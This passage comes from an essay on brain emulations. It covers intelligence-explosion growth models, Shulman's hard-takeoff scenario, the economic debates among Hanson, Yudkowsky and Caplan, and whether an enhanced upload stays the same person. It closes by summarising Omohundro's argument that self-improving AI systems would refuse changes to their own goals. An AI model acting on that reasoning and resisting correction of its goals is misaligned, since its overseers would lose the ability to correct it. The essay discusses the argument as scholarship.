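A bottleneck of this kind also changes the long-run result. The model with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 gave an explosion after 34 years. If a tenth of the work can never go faster, however, research effort can rise at most tenfold, while the problems keep getting harder. Growth then peaks at 1.7 times its initial rate, when ability has risen ninefold. After about 55 years, ability is 81 times its starting level, and growth has fallen back to its initial rate and continues to slow.

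Research has to wait much more in some fields than in others. Mathematicians hardly have to wait at all, but Yudkowsky observes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that faster astronomers would mostly be more frustrated about telescope time. He tells these fields apart by whether their equipment sits idle at night. Nobody would leave a large telescope or a particle accelerator idle, but most laboratories close while the researchers sleep, so people must be holding up the work there more than equipment is.

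He also argues that bottlenecks change. A robot arm that works 1,000 times faster than its human operator is of little use, but once fast uploads are waiting for slow arms, better arms become the best investment available. He suggests imagining a fast civilisation in a box with slow internet access, which would do everything it could to get faster hands and meanwhile draw every possible conclusion from the data it already had.

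This is a good reason not to treat the tenfold limit as permanent, but it doesn't show that the shortest timetables are achievable. Building faster instruments is itself physical work, and the first of them would have to be made with the slow instruments that already exist. Some experiments also have to wait for natural processes, such as the aging of mice.

Yudkowsky illustrates the effect of such delays with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, just enough for the reaction to grow. More than 99 percent of the new neutrons appeared almost immediately, but about 0.6 percent came later, from the decay of fission products. The immediate neutrons alone weren't enough to sustain the reaction, so growth had to wait for the late ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons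 had been enough, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Uploads could benefit from changes to their software sooner than from new factories and instruments, which take time to build. How abruptly their improvement could accelerate depends on whether they can keep improving through software alone.

### Shulman's hard takeoff

That is what Shulman argued in 2008, in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. "Hard takeoff" means a rise in capability too fast for the rest of the world to respond to. In his scenario the hardware stays fixed, and what improves is the software that emulates the brain. He uses three quantities. The hardware base *h* is the amount of computing power the project has. The efficiency *e* is the number of uploaded researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The stock of knowledge *s* is the total number of researcher-years that the project has spent on improving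 emulation. The stock grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e

and e itself rises as s does. The uploads study how to run uploads more cheaply, each success frees hardware for more uploads, and these join the research.

The process starts when running an uploaded engineer becomes cheaper than hiring a human one. By then, a few thousand human employees of mixed ability will have been making good progress. The project then copies its best engineers, and Shulman thinks it could run many millions of them at once if a government gives it a large share of the country's computers. He concludes that each software improvement would have little effect if the project had little hardware, but that with a lot of hardware, the improvements would set off an explosion.

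The equation supports only part of this. Multiplying h by ten lets the project reach every level of knowledge in a tenth of the time, whatever the relation between knowledge and efficiency. More hardware therefore can't turn a slowdown caused by dwindling returns into an explosion, but it can make either happen very quickly. Going from thousands of researchers to millions would fit ten years of progress into less than four days if the copies worked together perfectly. This would look like an explosion to people outside the project, even if progress stalled the following week.

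But the copies probably wouldn't work together perfectly. If λ for extra researchers is 0.5, a thousand times as many achieve only 32 times as much, and ten years of progress takes almost four months. Yudkowsky himself thinks that human science "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, and that an extra decade is worth much more than extra people. He cites a chess game of 1999 in which Garry Kasparov played against a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. The team played far better than its best members could have done alone, but Kasparov won. (Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which makes the game weaker evidence.)

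Copies of one upload would avoid some of these problems, since they wouldn't need separate training and would understand each other well. But they would still have to talk or write to each other, as the chess team did. If the hardware allows it, an operator would therefore do better to use at least some of it to run uploads faster, because a faster researcher can build on each result as soon as it arrives.

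Shulman's scenario also requires a lot of spare hardware. By the earlier estimate of how much computing emulation needs, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 uploads that can learn. A project with that many would have no more researchers than before. Millions of copies would be possible only if emulation needs far less computing than estimated, or if there is a large hardware overhang.

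The gains in efficiency must end somewhere too, as Hanson expected. Suppose the first emulation uses 10²² calculations per second and the simplest adequate one needs 10¹⁸. Researchers can improve efficiency 10,000-fold, or about 13 doublings, and no further unless they change how the mind works. Yudkowsky suspected they would already know how. In the 2008 debate, he argued that any technology able to make uploads a thousand times cheaper without driving them insane could also upgrade them. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed, and most of the savings would come from removing the excess. His answer seems right for the early savings, since someone can remove useless detail by trial and error without learning what the rest does, but it becomes less convincing as the excess runs out.

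### Would a leading project pull away?

Hanson's other objection was economic. A company that can make uploads for less than they earn will become rich, he wrote in the debate, but wealth doesn't make it better than other companies at finding further improvements. Yudkowsky replied that the company would get its researchers at wholesale prices while its competitors paid retail, so its advantage would keep growing. Hanson said this ignored opportunity cost. Any upload the company uses for research is one it could have rented out at the market price, so the research costs it as much as it would cost anyone else. He added that if buying from oneself were such an advantage, conglomerates would do better than they do.

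Hanson's reply works if there is a market for uploads. Shulman was describing the time before one exists, when a single project knows how to make uploads at a reasonable price but has not sold any, so its rivals can't rent its engineers. The economist James Miller pointed out that a rival with good prospects could still borrow all the money it needed, but the money would buy only human researchers working at human speed.

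Hanson doubted that secrecy could keep the leading project much more than a year ahead, because information leaks and few different approaches seem possible. But a large speed-up would turn that year into centuries of subjective time for the uploads. Brown's 1999 argument had the same weakness. So even a short lead could matter more than Hanson thought, if the first uploads are fast and can do useful work without waiting for experiments. His conclusion holds if they run at about human speed, as they would if hardware were scarce.

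Even Hanson forecast rapid growth. He expected the economy to settle into a faster rate of growth, as it had after farming and industry arrived. In Yudkowsky's summary, Hanson's figures imply that the world economy would take between a month and a year to double, compared with about two decades now. If it doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times as large after a year, even without further acceleration.

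### Returns from better minds

Most of this concerns faster, cheaper or more numerous minds. Yudkowsky thinks it misses the most important possibility, which is more intelligent minds. He writes in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that a chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, but a chimpanzee can't do in four years what a human does in one. He expected that someone would try to make uploads more intelligent, and that those uploads would then improve themselves further.

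His main evidence that such improvements needn't become drastically harder is human evolution. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he notes that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also argues that past economic growth is a poor guide, because no discovery so far, including farming and science, has let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the way those neurons work. An upload that could change its own brain could use the improved brain to work on further improvements.

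He also considers a serious objection, that most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from a few thresholds that a species crosses only once, such as learning to talk and to think in abstractions. Language lets knowledge build up over generations, so a small difference in brains could lead to a huge difference in achievement. In that case, improving a human brain by the same amount again would not bring a comparable gain. Yudkowsky accepts that there were thresholds but finds it hard to believe that humans have already crossed all the important ones. For example, people still can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another or rewrite their own thinking to suit a new problem.

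Neither side has enough evidence to settle this. Evolution's changes took millions of years and didn't require understanding, so the time they took is weak evidence of how hard they would be for an engineer. The objection is also somewhat weaker for uploads, which can at least copy a skilled mind whole. But copying a skill into a different mind is a further step, and it could be very hard with a brain that nobody understands.

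Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the same kind of loop in AI systems that do AI research on a fixed amount of hardware. Sceptics of this loop also expect physical bottlenecks to slow it. Brown's contrast between brains and designed minds suggests that AI systems would have an advantage over uploads in improving themselves.

### Uploads that build other minds

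Because brains are hard to modify, uploads could choose to improve something other than themselves. Salamon presented this view in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. Like Hanson, she compared the brain to spaghetti code. But she argued that if human researchers can design an artificial mind, uploaded researchers can do so sooner. She therefore thought that a world of uploads would be unstable and would end either with artificial general intelligence, meaning a designed mind as capable as a human in all areas, or with a lasting halt to research.

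In the 2008 debate, Shulman had asked Hanson to suppose that an upload spends a subjective century studying everything relevant, which takes eight hours, and then splits into a million copies that each run at 1,000 times human speed. Could they really fail to build a superhuman artificial mind in a month? Together they would have about 83 million years of work, and each copy would have 83 subjective years to build on earlier results. They could also experiment on working emulations to learn how human minds work.

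Hanson, who had worked in artificial intelligence, expected the problems to be very hard to solve, though he allowed that such a rich society might manage it. Computing power is a more immediate obstacle. A million copies running at a thousand times human speed need as much of it as a billion uploads at human speed. A few thousand uploads at human speed would take tens of thousands of years to do the same amount of work.

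If Salamon and Shulman are right, uploads might never enhance themselves very much. Once a designed mind could do better research than the uploads, it would make most further improvements, and progress would no longer depend on understanding the brain. The designed mind might eventually find ways to enhance the uploads too, if anyone still wanted that.

The designed minds might also arrive before uploads. Salamon pointed out that progress in any technology that uploading requires would also help people build artificial minds modelled on the brain. She was least sure about whether anyone could make uploading arrive first.

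## Would it pay an individual upload to improve itself?

An upload that controls its own computer can turn down an improvement, even one that is sure to work. It could instead save the money or spend it on faster processors, a second copy of itself, training in a new trade or a more comfortable virtual house. So uploads would need a reason to prefer self-improvement to these alternatives.

### Costs and gains

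The financial side of the choice comes down to one condition. Let *N* be the number of copies that share an improvement, *w* what each of them earns in a year, *g* the proportional gain in those earnings, *T* the number of years for which the gain lasts, and *C* the cost. The improvement pays if

N × w × g × T > C

Suppose w is 1, so that every sum is a multiple of one upload's yearly earnings. An improvement costs 10, raises earnings by 5 percent and lasts 50 years. An upload working alone earns an extra 2.5 over that time, so it ends up 7.5 worse off. Four copies that split the cost would break even, and ten would earn an extra 25 between them and end up 15 better off.

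The cost includes research, tests on copies, and earnings lost while the upload gets used to its altered mind. An upload that feared it would no longer be itself would have another reason not to modify itself. The gain may also last much less than 50 years, because someone may find a better modification, or competitors may adopt the same one and customers would then stop paying extra for it.

An upload could gain skills by training instead of editing its own mind. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom lists the steps needed to download a skill into a brain: read the existing synapses, work out what they encode, find changes that add the skill without damaging anything else, and make those changes. He thinks this would take a mature superintelligence, and that until then the best method is still to read, think, talk and meditate. Uploading would make only the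 first and last steps easy, so for many skills an upload would gain more from studying than from spending the same money on editing itself.

### Interest rates at high speed

A gain that arrives in 50 years is worth less than the same gain today, because money in hand can earn interest in the meantime. At an interest rate *r*, the T in the condition becomes

(1 − 1/(1 + r)^T) / r

At 3 percent, this reduces the ten copies' gain from 25 to 12.9. At 5 percent, the gain falls to 9.1, and the improvement is no longer worthwhile.

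These are rates per calendar year, not per subjective year. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that interest rates would seem lower to a fast upload, which would make it less inclined to invest in the future. At 5 percent interest, savings double in about 14 calendar years, which an upload running 1,000 times faster than a human would experience as about 14,000 years.

But high speed makes an improvement look better than a savings account. The same upload would get 50 subjective years of use from the improvement in 18 calendar days, and its savings would earn almost nothing in that time. If its income keeps pace with its thinking, the ten copies' gain stays very close to 25.

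Hanson cautioned that if fast uploads can also make wealth grow faster, market interest rates should rise with their speed. *The Age of Em* assumes an economy that doubles every month. If interest rates matched that growth, an upload with a speed-up of 1,000 would face a rate of about 0.8 percent per subjective year, and the ten copies' gain would be worth about 20. At a speed-up of 100, the rate would be more than 8 percent and the gain would be worth about 6, well below the cost.

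Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan finds such growth absurd. Reviewing the book on Econlib in June 2016, he wrote that he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the present growth rate, because of zoning laws, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that people could have said the same before farming and industry, and growth jumped anyway. In his reply to Hanson, Caplan wrote that monthly doubling would require overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks. He thought one in a million was a generous estimate of its probability, even if uploads existed.

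If Caplan is right, interest rates would probably stay low, and fast uploads could almost ignore discounting. But the same bottlenecks would reduce their income, because an upload that spends most of its time waiting for slow factories can't earn 50 years' wages in 18 days.

### When extra hardware would do instead

Cheaper computers make improvements cheaper to test, so they might seem to give uploads more reason to improve themselves. They can also have the opposite effect. (The argument for this is an inference from ordinary price theory, not a finding from the literature on uploads.)

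Let *h* be the cost of running one upload for a year. In some jobs, only the total amount of thinking matters. If 100 clerks each become 5 percent better, they process as many insurance claims as 105 ordinary clerks. No employer would pay more for the improvement than it costs to run the five extra clerks, so it is worth at most 0.05 × h per clerk per year. It pays only if

N × g × h × T > k × h + R

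Here *k* is the number of upload-years of testing, and *R* covers costs that don't fall with the price of computers, such as laboratory work.

For the same ten copies, with k and R both equal to 5, the improvement is worth 25 and costs 10 when h is 1. If computers become ten times cheaper, its value falls to 2.5 but its cost falls only to 5.5. The improvement then loses money, and the copies would do better to rent a little more hardware. If R is zero, h cancels out, so the price of computers doesn't affect whether the improvement pays.

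This assumes that the number of copies stays the same. If total spending on hardware stays the same instead, there can now be 100 copies. The improvement is then worth 25 again and still costs only 5.5. Cheap computing therefore weakens an upload's motive to improve itself if it has few copies, but can strengthen that motive if the upload makes more copies as prices fall.

The condition also gives the minimum number of users that would justify a search by trial and error. Testing 1,000 altered copies for a subjective year each takes 1,000 upload-years, whatever computers cost. If the search found a 5 percent gain that lasted 50 years, at least 400 copies would have to use it to cover the cost of the hardware. Testing in stages would take only about 21 upload-years and reduce that number to nine.

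Hanson also expected low-wage uploads to use fewer computers and other productivity aids, because when wages fall, hiring another worker becomes cheaper relative to equipping existing workers better.

In other jobs, no amount of ordinary thinking can replace better thinking. Suppose an upload is unable to find a certain proof. A thousand copies would fail too, because they all have the same limitation. If an improvement gives each copy one chance in a thousand, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts will succeed. In this case, cheap computers make the improvement more valuable, because they make all those attempts affordable. Better thinking also matters when an upload already runs as fast as its hardware allows and has to finish a long chain of reasoning sooner.

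Nobody knows how much of this work an economy of uploads would have. Hanson pointed out in 1996 that companies pay little extra for high IQs, which suggests that quantity can replace quality in much of today's work. But no company can currently hire anyone cleverer than the cleverest human, so today's salaries are weak evidence of what such a mind could earn.

### The subsistence-wage argument

An upload might want an improvement and be unable to afford it. Hanson's 1994 essay explains why most uploads could be poor.

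The contract lawyer in that essay doesn't mind whether she has copies. She would agree to one even if it had to borrow the money for its brain and body, as long as its wages would repay the loan and still leave it a life worth living. Uploads like her will keep agreeing to copies while that remains true, and each copy adds to the competition for work. A few such uploads are enough to push wages in contract law down to nearly the lowest that any capable upload will accept. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs, and copies of the upload who accepts the lowest wage do much of the work.

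Wages would stop falling if no capable upload thought more copies were worth making. Hanson doubted that this would happen early, because investors would look for people who value life even when it is hard. He expected wages to fall towards subsistence, where they cover only the cost of running the upload.

An upload in that position has almost nothing to invest. If it costs 1 a year to run and earns 1.02, it would need 500 subjective years to save 10. A 5 percent improvement would more than triple its yearly surplus, from 0.02 to about 0.07, because uploads in Hanson's scenario are paid for work completed rather than time spent. But if it borrowed 10 without interest to pay for the improvement, the extra income would take almost 200 years to repay the loan. Ten copies that shared the loan and the improvement could repay it in about 20 years.

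Poor uploads would therefore still gain from improving themselves, but lenders would have much of the say over which ones could. Hanson did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. He thought that in the long run, the most numerous uploads would be those that put their money wherever it earned the most, including into new skills, and gave up "frills" that didn't make them more productive. Such uploads would buy a modification that made them better workers but not one that only made life more enjoyable.

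Uploads with income besides wages could escape these limits. Hanson expected total wealth to rise even as wages fell, so an upload that owned shares or property and made few copies could grow richer without working. It could easily pay for improvements, but it would have less need to earn more.

In a mailing-list exchange with Hanson in July 2000, Billy Brown objected that uploads would also buy things, which should help to hold wages up, and that copying one would take a team of specialists weeks or months and cost millions. Hanson replied that a model that included the extra demand gave the same result, and that software is easy to copy once there is a second machine to run it on. Both replies seem right. However much uploads spend, someone can profit from making another one as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Extra demand could make hardware more expensive, but then higher wages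 would only cover a higher cost of living.

### Would uploads own their earnings?

Caplan objects to Hanson's assumptions about what the workers would be like, not to the low wages. In an earlier exchange on Econlib, the two agreed that intelligent machines would earn only enough to subsist, while biological humans would own most of the capital and stay rich.

In his 2016 review, he asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics with little personal life, and motivate the copies with the threat of hunger, pain or sudden death. He expected uploads to be slaves who owned nothing. An upload in that position couldn't invest in itself, and its owner would decide whether an improvement was worth the money.

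Hanson replied that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical work. He thought the best guide to uploads was the few hundred most productive people alive today, who don't work in fear of torture. He accepted that uploads might be somewhat more submissive than people are now and work longer hours. He noted that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and were still recognisably like us.

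Caplan answered that Hanson's evidence came from workers who were free to quit. Stalin's leading nuclear scientists weren't, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing for their lives. Caplan argued that threats would work even better on uploads. An owner who doesn't know what each slave can do will set some quotas too high and punish people who can't meet them. Since most uploads would be copies of a few people, their owners would know much more precisely what to demand.

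In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson pointed out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment for their uploads or die against their will. He also thought slavery had been rare in history, but Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some of Hanson's historical claims were wrong and others disputable.

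Caplan also checked claims from five pages of *The Age of Em* and judged that Hanson was about 80 percent wrong. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 12 disagreements among 19 usable claims, or 63 percent. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's assumption that uploads would be like robots. Both economists think competition would favour the most productive combination of people, training and mental adjustments, but they disagree about whether the resulting workers would be obedient.

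The Soviet bomb is evidence that frightened people can do difficult scientific work, but their masters could check the result with a single explosion. An enslaved upload asked to find ways of improving its own mind could keep its best ideas to itself, and its owner might never know. An obedient upload could still be enhanced, though, because it would accept whatever changes its owner ordered.

### Letting someone else pay

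If improvements are easy to copy, an upload that owns its earnings may prefer to wait for another upload to pay, which economists call free-riding. Suppose ten unrelated uploads could all use the modification in the first example, and anyone can copy it once it exists. If one upload pays the full cost, it ends up 7.5 worse off, while the other nine each gain 2.5 without paying. If all ten wait, they miss a combined gain of 15.

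Licensing is one remedy, since everyone comes out ahead if the upload that pays for the modification charges each of the other nine a fee between about 0.84 and 2.5. But buyers will want to test a modification before paying for it, and a test copy already contains it. Someone could also steal an improved upload and compare it with an older version to see exactly what changed.

Hanson suggested a way for uploads to recover the cost of training. A family of copies could sell its labour instead of its methods, charging well above its running costs until it had recovered its investment. It would decide centrally how many copies to make so that its members didn't undercut each other. A family that had improved itself could recover the cost in the same way, provided nobody stole a member.

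Secrecy would protect the investment for a while. In the example, ten improved copies together earn an extra 0.5 a year, so they would have to keep the secret for 20 years to recover a cost of 10. If they could find work at a speed-up of 20, that would take one calendar year, about the longest lead Hanson expected any project to keep. They would also have to guard against piracy, perhaps by refusing to travel over networks they didn't trust.

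Copies of the same upload, which Hanson calls a clan, are well placed to share the cost of an improvement, since a change that works in one will probably work in the others. Caplan's *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, quotes Hanson's explanation that a clan with a large share of a large labour market must itself be large. If a clan supplies 30 percent of a market of a million workers, it has at least 300,000 members. If each contributed up to 2.5, they could pay up to 750,000 for an improvement that a lone upload would refuse at a price of 10. The largest clans therefore have by far the strongest financial motive to improve themselves.

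Some clan members might still try to avoid paying their share. Hanson suggested that lenders could lend to a whole family, or refuse loans to every member after one deliberately defaulted. A clan could use similar rules to collect contributions. Agreeing on what to improve might be harder, because Hanson expected someone with a million near-identical relatives to try especially hard to be different.

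An upload could avoid most of these arguments by borrowing the money and buying the modification before making any copies. Each copy would then start with the improvement and a share of the debt.

### Reasons other than income

An improvement can be worth having even if it never pays for itself. The lone upload in the example falls 7.5 short of covering its costs. It should still go ahead if having a better mind is worth at least 0.15 a year to it, or 15 percent of its original income, for 50 years.

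In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that it could be very good for most people to have mental and emotional capacities far beyond the present human range. He describes someone who improves gradually. At first, this person finds difficult books easier to follow, hears structure in music that they used to miss, and gives up four hours of television a day to play in a jazz band and write a novel. By age 170, they have invented new art forms and speak a language that can express thoughts unenhanced humans can't have.

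Bostrom says that people already value these capacities and he is only extending an ordinary preference. His essay sets aside cost, risk and effects on society, so it gives an upload a reason to want a better mind but no way to tell how much to give up for one. His *Letter from Utopia* makes the case for a better mind more simply. In a passage that In the Medieval Middle (2007) quotes, he writes that mind is a means, because people without wisdom lose their way, but it is "also an end".

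Opinion polls might not reveal how many people feel this way. Bostrom cites a survey in which only 27 percent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or older. When later asked whether reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise, and avoiding tobacco, alcohol and stress, 64 percent said yes. If people are this inconsistent about a longer life, their answers about a different kind of mind would be even less reliable.

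Curiosity could make an upload want to become more intelligent. Bostrom told Bi that since his teens he has thought of philosophy as having a deadline, because artificial or enhanced minds would eventually do it much better. He therefore concentrated on questions that might need an answer sooner. An upload that cared about questions that could wait would have good reason to enhance itself before tackling them.

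But curiosity might also make an upload hold back. Bostrom added that people with extremely long lives might not want to solve every mystery at once. He suggested that ignorance could become scarce, and worth saving like a rare champagne for a special occasion. The problem would be worse for a fast upload, which could run out of interesting questions long before its biological friends did.

An upload might prefer to do something else. In 1998, Max More remarked that superfast minds could choose to work mainly on increasing intelligence but "may find other pursuits just as interesting". Uploads would still have human interests, and few humans devote their lives to neuroscience. But More's remark is a better prediction about a typical upload than about what uploads as a whole would achieve, because if copying is easy, one person with a passion for self-improvement could be copied many times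 to work on it.

Status would give uploads a reason to compete even if they had everything else they wanted. According to *New Book Summary*, Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* treats status as something that would stay limited however advanced technology became. An upload that becomes 5 percent more able rises in rank, unless all the others improve by the same amount. Each may still keep enhancing itself to avoid falling behind. This could lead to a lot of enhancement without making anyone more satisfied.

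Status depends on what people admire, though, and they may not admire an ability that someone has bought. In his Astral Codex Ten review of Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander points out that a helicopter can already take people to the top of Everest, but only those who climb it feel proud. He also imagines sport among people with robot bodies, where the richest player has the best body and always wins. An upload that loved excellence might refuse modification for the same reason some athletes refuse drugs. Or it might want a better mind to attempt harder things, as Bostrom's 170-year-old does with a game that stretches every faculty.

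### When nothing practical depends on it

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a world in which superintelligent machines do everything useful better than people can, and technology can reshape human nature at will. He calls this "post-instrumentality". An upload there would earn nothing extra by improving itself, since nobody would need its work, and it would pay almost nothing for the improvement. Both sides of the investment condition would be close to zero, so only the upload's other reasons for improving itself would matter.

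Even the usual non-financial reasons for self-improvement would be weaker. Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom distinguishes "shallow redundancy", when machines take over people's jobs, from "deep redundancy", when they make almost all effort unnecessary. Nobody would need to exercise or study, because tiny robots could condition the body overnight and a machine could write new knowledge directly into the brain. An upload could become wiser without doing anything to deserve credit for it.

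Bostrom still gives enhancement a large part in a good life. The Independent reports that he offers "five rings of defence" against futility, and that cognitive enhancement could allow new kinds of experience and a deeper appreciation of nature. Alexander gives the example of someone who acquires the critic Harold Bloom's taste and spends eternity with the great books, or who becomes able to enjoy art as far beyond present humans as Shakespeare is beyond a frog. Machines could also give people what Bostrom calls "artificial purpose" by setting them difficult challenges that use their enhanced abilities.

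But an upload with this much control over itself would have easier ways to be content. It could increase its capacity for pleasure without changing its intelligence. If it became bored, it could change what it found interesting. Bostrom himself points out that some pleasures need no improvement. A person may exhaust Shakespeare after a few decades of study, but the 162,330th cup of tea can be as good as one from a century earlier.

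Uploads that want to understand things, not just feel as if they do, therefore have the strongest reason to improve their minds. Hammerton notes that Bostrom doesn't work out how to weigh rich experience against a lack of meaning. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and someone whose efforts are redundant can't do that, however clever they become. Bostrom thinks that loving and appreciating what is good could be enough. If so, enhancement could make an upload's life more meaningful by letting the upload appreciate more.

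Some people might prefer to understand less. Alexander wonders whether those who regretted learning the answers to religious questions could go somewhere that would erase the knowledge and lower their IQ back to 100, so that they couldn't work the answers out again.

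## Would the enhanced mind still be the same person with the same values?

People who pay to improve themselves usually expect to be around to enjoy the result. An upload would have much less reason to pay for a better mind if it thought the change would replace it with someone else or make it stop caring about its friends and work.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *b* be the proportion by which an improvement would make the upload's future better. Let *q* be how much the upload cares about the altered mind's future compared with its own unaltered future, so that q is 1 if it cares equally about both. Even if the improvement is free, a self-interested upload should accept it only if

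q × (1 + b) > 1

A 5 percent improvement fails this test when q is 0.95. When q is 0.5, the improved life has to be more than twice as good as the old one. Here q is the chance of surviving if people either survive a change or don't, or how much of the person is left if survival is a matter of degree.

### What it takes to survive a change

According to physical theories of identity, a person lasts only as long as a particular brain or body does. Someone who believes this would probably refuse to upload, and someone who is unsure might too. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that uploading is irrational because nobody can eliminate the risk that it will fail.

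An upload that accepted a physical theory of personal identity would have to regard itself as a new person, who began when the program first ran. Its computer is the nearest thing it has to a body, so moving to a faster machine might be fatal, while completely redesigning its mind on the old machine might not be. Few uploads would believe this, since they could change computers without noticing.

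Psychological theories are more favorable to uploads. The philosopher Eric Olson explains that, on these theories, you are the same person as yesterday because your mental properties resemble yesterday's and were caused by them. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of professional philosophers in which 34 percent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17 percent a biological one.

The simplest psychological theory relies on memory, which leads to a famous contradiction. Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, gives an example from the 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid. A general remembers capturing a flag as a young officer, and the officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. If memory makes people identical, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general must also be the boy. But the theory also implies that he is not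 the boy, because he doesn't remember the flogging.

The usual repair is to require only an unbroken chain, in which each stage of a life is strongly connected to the one before. On this view, an upload could also survive a long series of enhancements. Chalmers thinks it is reasonable to hold that someone survives overhauling his mind one component at a time, if each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the last.

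He supports a similar claim about uploading with the example of Dave, who has 1 percent of his brain replaced by silicon every month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any single month's replacement kills him. Dave's new parts do exactly what the old ones did, so he still thinks and feels as he did at the start, but every step of enhancement changes how the mind works. Suppose each step preserves 99 percent of the upload's existing memories, habits and desires. After 100 steps about 37 percent of the original set would remain, and after 500 steps less than 1 percent, even though each step changed very little.

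### Survival by degrees

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that the strength of the psychological connections between the earlier and later person matters more than whether they count as the same person. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, explains the idea with a "hemisphere upgrade" that replaces half your brain with powerful silicon circuits. Most people feel that the person who wakes up must definitely be either them or someone else. Parfit disagreed, because he didn't believe in anything like a soul that could settle the question. He compared people to nations. Whether England was the same nation after the Norman Conquest of 1066 depends on how much continuity we require, and once we know what changed and what stayed the same, there is nothing more to discover.

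If Parfit is right, it makes sense to care about a future mind because it has your memories and will carry out your plans, and to care less as those connections weaken. In the formula, q falls gradually as changes accumulate. Weir concludes that people who value these connections have good reason to prefer enhancements that preserve human nature. An upload that reasoned this way would gladly buy a faster computer, which leaves its mind unchanged, but would accept a redesign of its mind only for a large benefit.

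Weir also thinks Parfit's view undermines the motive for enhancement. He argues that people want a better future because they expect to be there in a deep sense, but they think they can survive a radical change only because they take identity to be a mere pattern. He considers a reply by the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who argues that someone who loves cubes and learns that they are just solids with six square faces should start valuing such solids. Likewise, someone who learns that survival is just psychological continuity should start valuing continuity. Weir answers that someone who values amethyst because they believe it magically prevents drunkenness can reasonably stop valuing it after learning that it is ordinary violet quartz.

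Weir's example is fair, but it matters less to an upload than to a biological person deciding whether to become one. If only a pattern survives, that is true of the upload's future whether or not it alters itself. The upload may care less about both futures, and so be less willing to give up anything now for later benefits. But q is a comparison of the two futures, so it could still be close to 1.

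Schneider is more worried about medium-sized changes. Erasing someone's childhood memories would clearly break the pattern, while routine cell repair would not. She finds it hard to say whether the pattern would survive erasing memories of a bad relationship, adding a memory chip or gaining a bat's ability to navigate by sound. She suggests that changes which imitate the brain's natural development might be safe. But becoming superintelligent would probably require changes that don't, and unless supporters of enhancement can say which ones a person would survive, she thinks it may be an "alluring path to suicide".

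### "Death forward"

Agar objects to radical enhancement even if it happens slowly. The philosophy blogger John Danaher summarises part of Agar's argument in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014). People organise their lives through memories of their past, and they reconstruct those memories using their present mental abilities. An upload's stored memories could therefore remain intact while a greatly altered mind rebuilt them into something the original wouldn't recognise. In another post, for IEET, Danaher notes that Agar assumes a psychological theory of identity, but thinks the argument would probably work on a biological theory too.

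Danaher asked why someone couldn't become radically enhanced in stages, each with strong links to the one before. Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, replied that gradual dementia is less frightening than sudden dementia, but people have good reason to prevent both. He doesn't think enhanced beings or chimpanzees are objectively inferior, but his own values make it a mistake for him to become either. He cares about his family in distinctively human ways and about Jane Austen's novels for what they reveal about human beings. He expects a radically enhanced mind to care much less about both.

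The comparison with dementia shows that a bad change is still bad when it happens in small steps, but not that enhancement is a bad change. Dementia destroys the abilities that let someone love Austen, while enhancement would add to them, and many adults still enjoy books they loved as children. Agar's stronger point is that how much a person would lose depends on what they value now. Someone devoted to mathematics could lose very little by becoming cleverer, whereas someone whose happiness depends on a marriage between equals could lose a great deal.

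Alexander Chislenko, who wrote about future technology, described the same fear in a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay. He observed that changing something beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even if every change is an improvement, and he called this "death forward". He thought the problem and its solution were both subjective. The solution was to "junk the outdated concept of static identity, and think of yourself as a process".

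Chislenko's advice is sensible for anyone who fears change itself, because nobody stays the same anyway. Even an upload that refused every modification would change over a thousand subjective years of experience. But dementia is also a process, so someone who takes the advice still has to decide which directions the process should take, and that decision depends on their values.

### Would a mind protect its own goals?

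In his 1998 comments on Vinge's essay, Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would keep its most fundamental values. In his example, a superintelligence could devote itself to making as many park benches as possible, and it would not rebel against this goal merely because it was clever enough to see that the goal was odd.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, developed this into a general argument about artificial systems that can improve themselves. He expected them to express their goals as a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and to protect this rule from modification. The reasoning goes like this:

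1. A system chooses between actions by predicting their results and scoring them with its present goals.
2. Changing its goals is one of the actions it could take.
3. If it did so, it would later work towards something else, and its present goals would be less well served.
4. So the change gets a low score, and the system rejects it.

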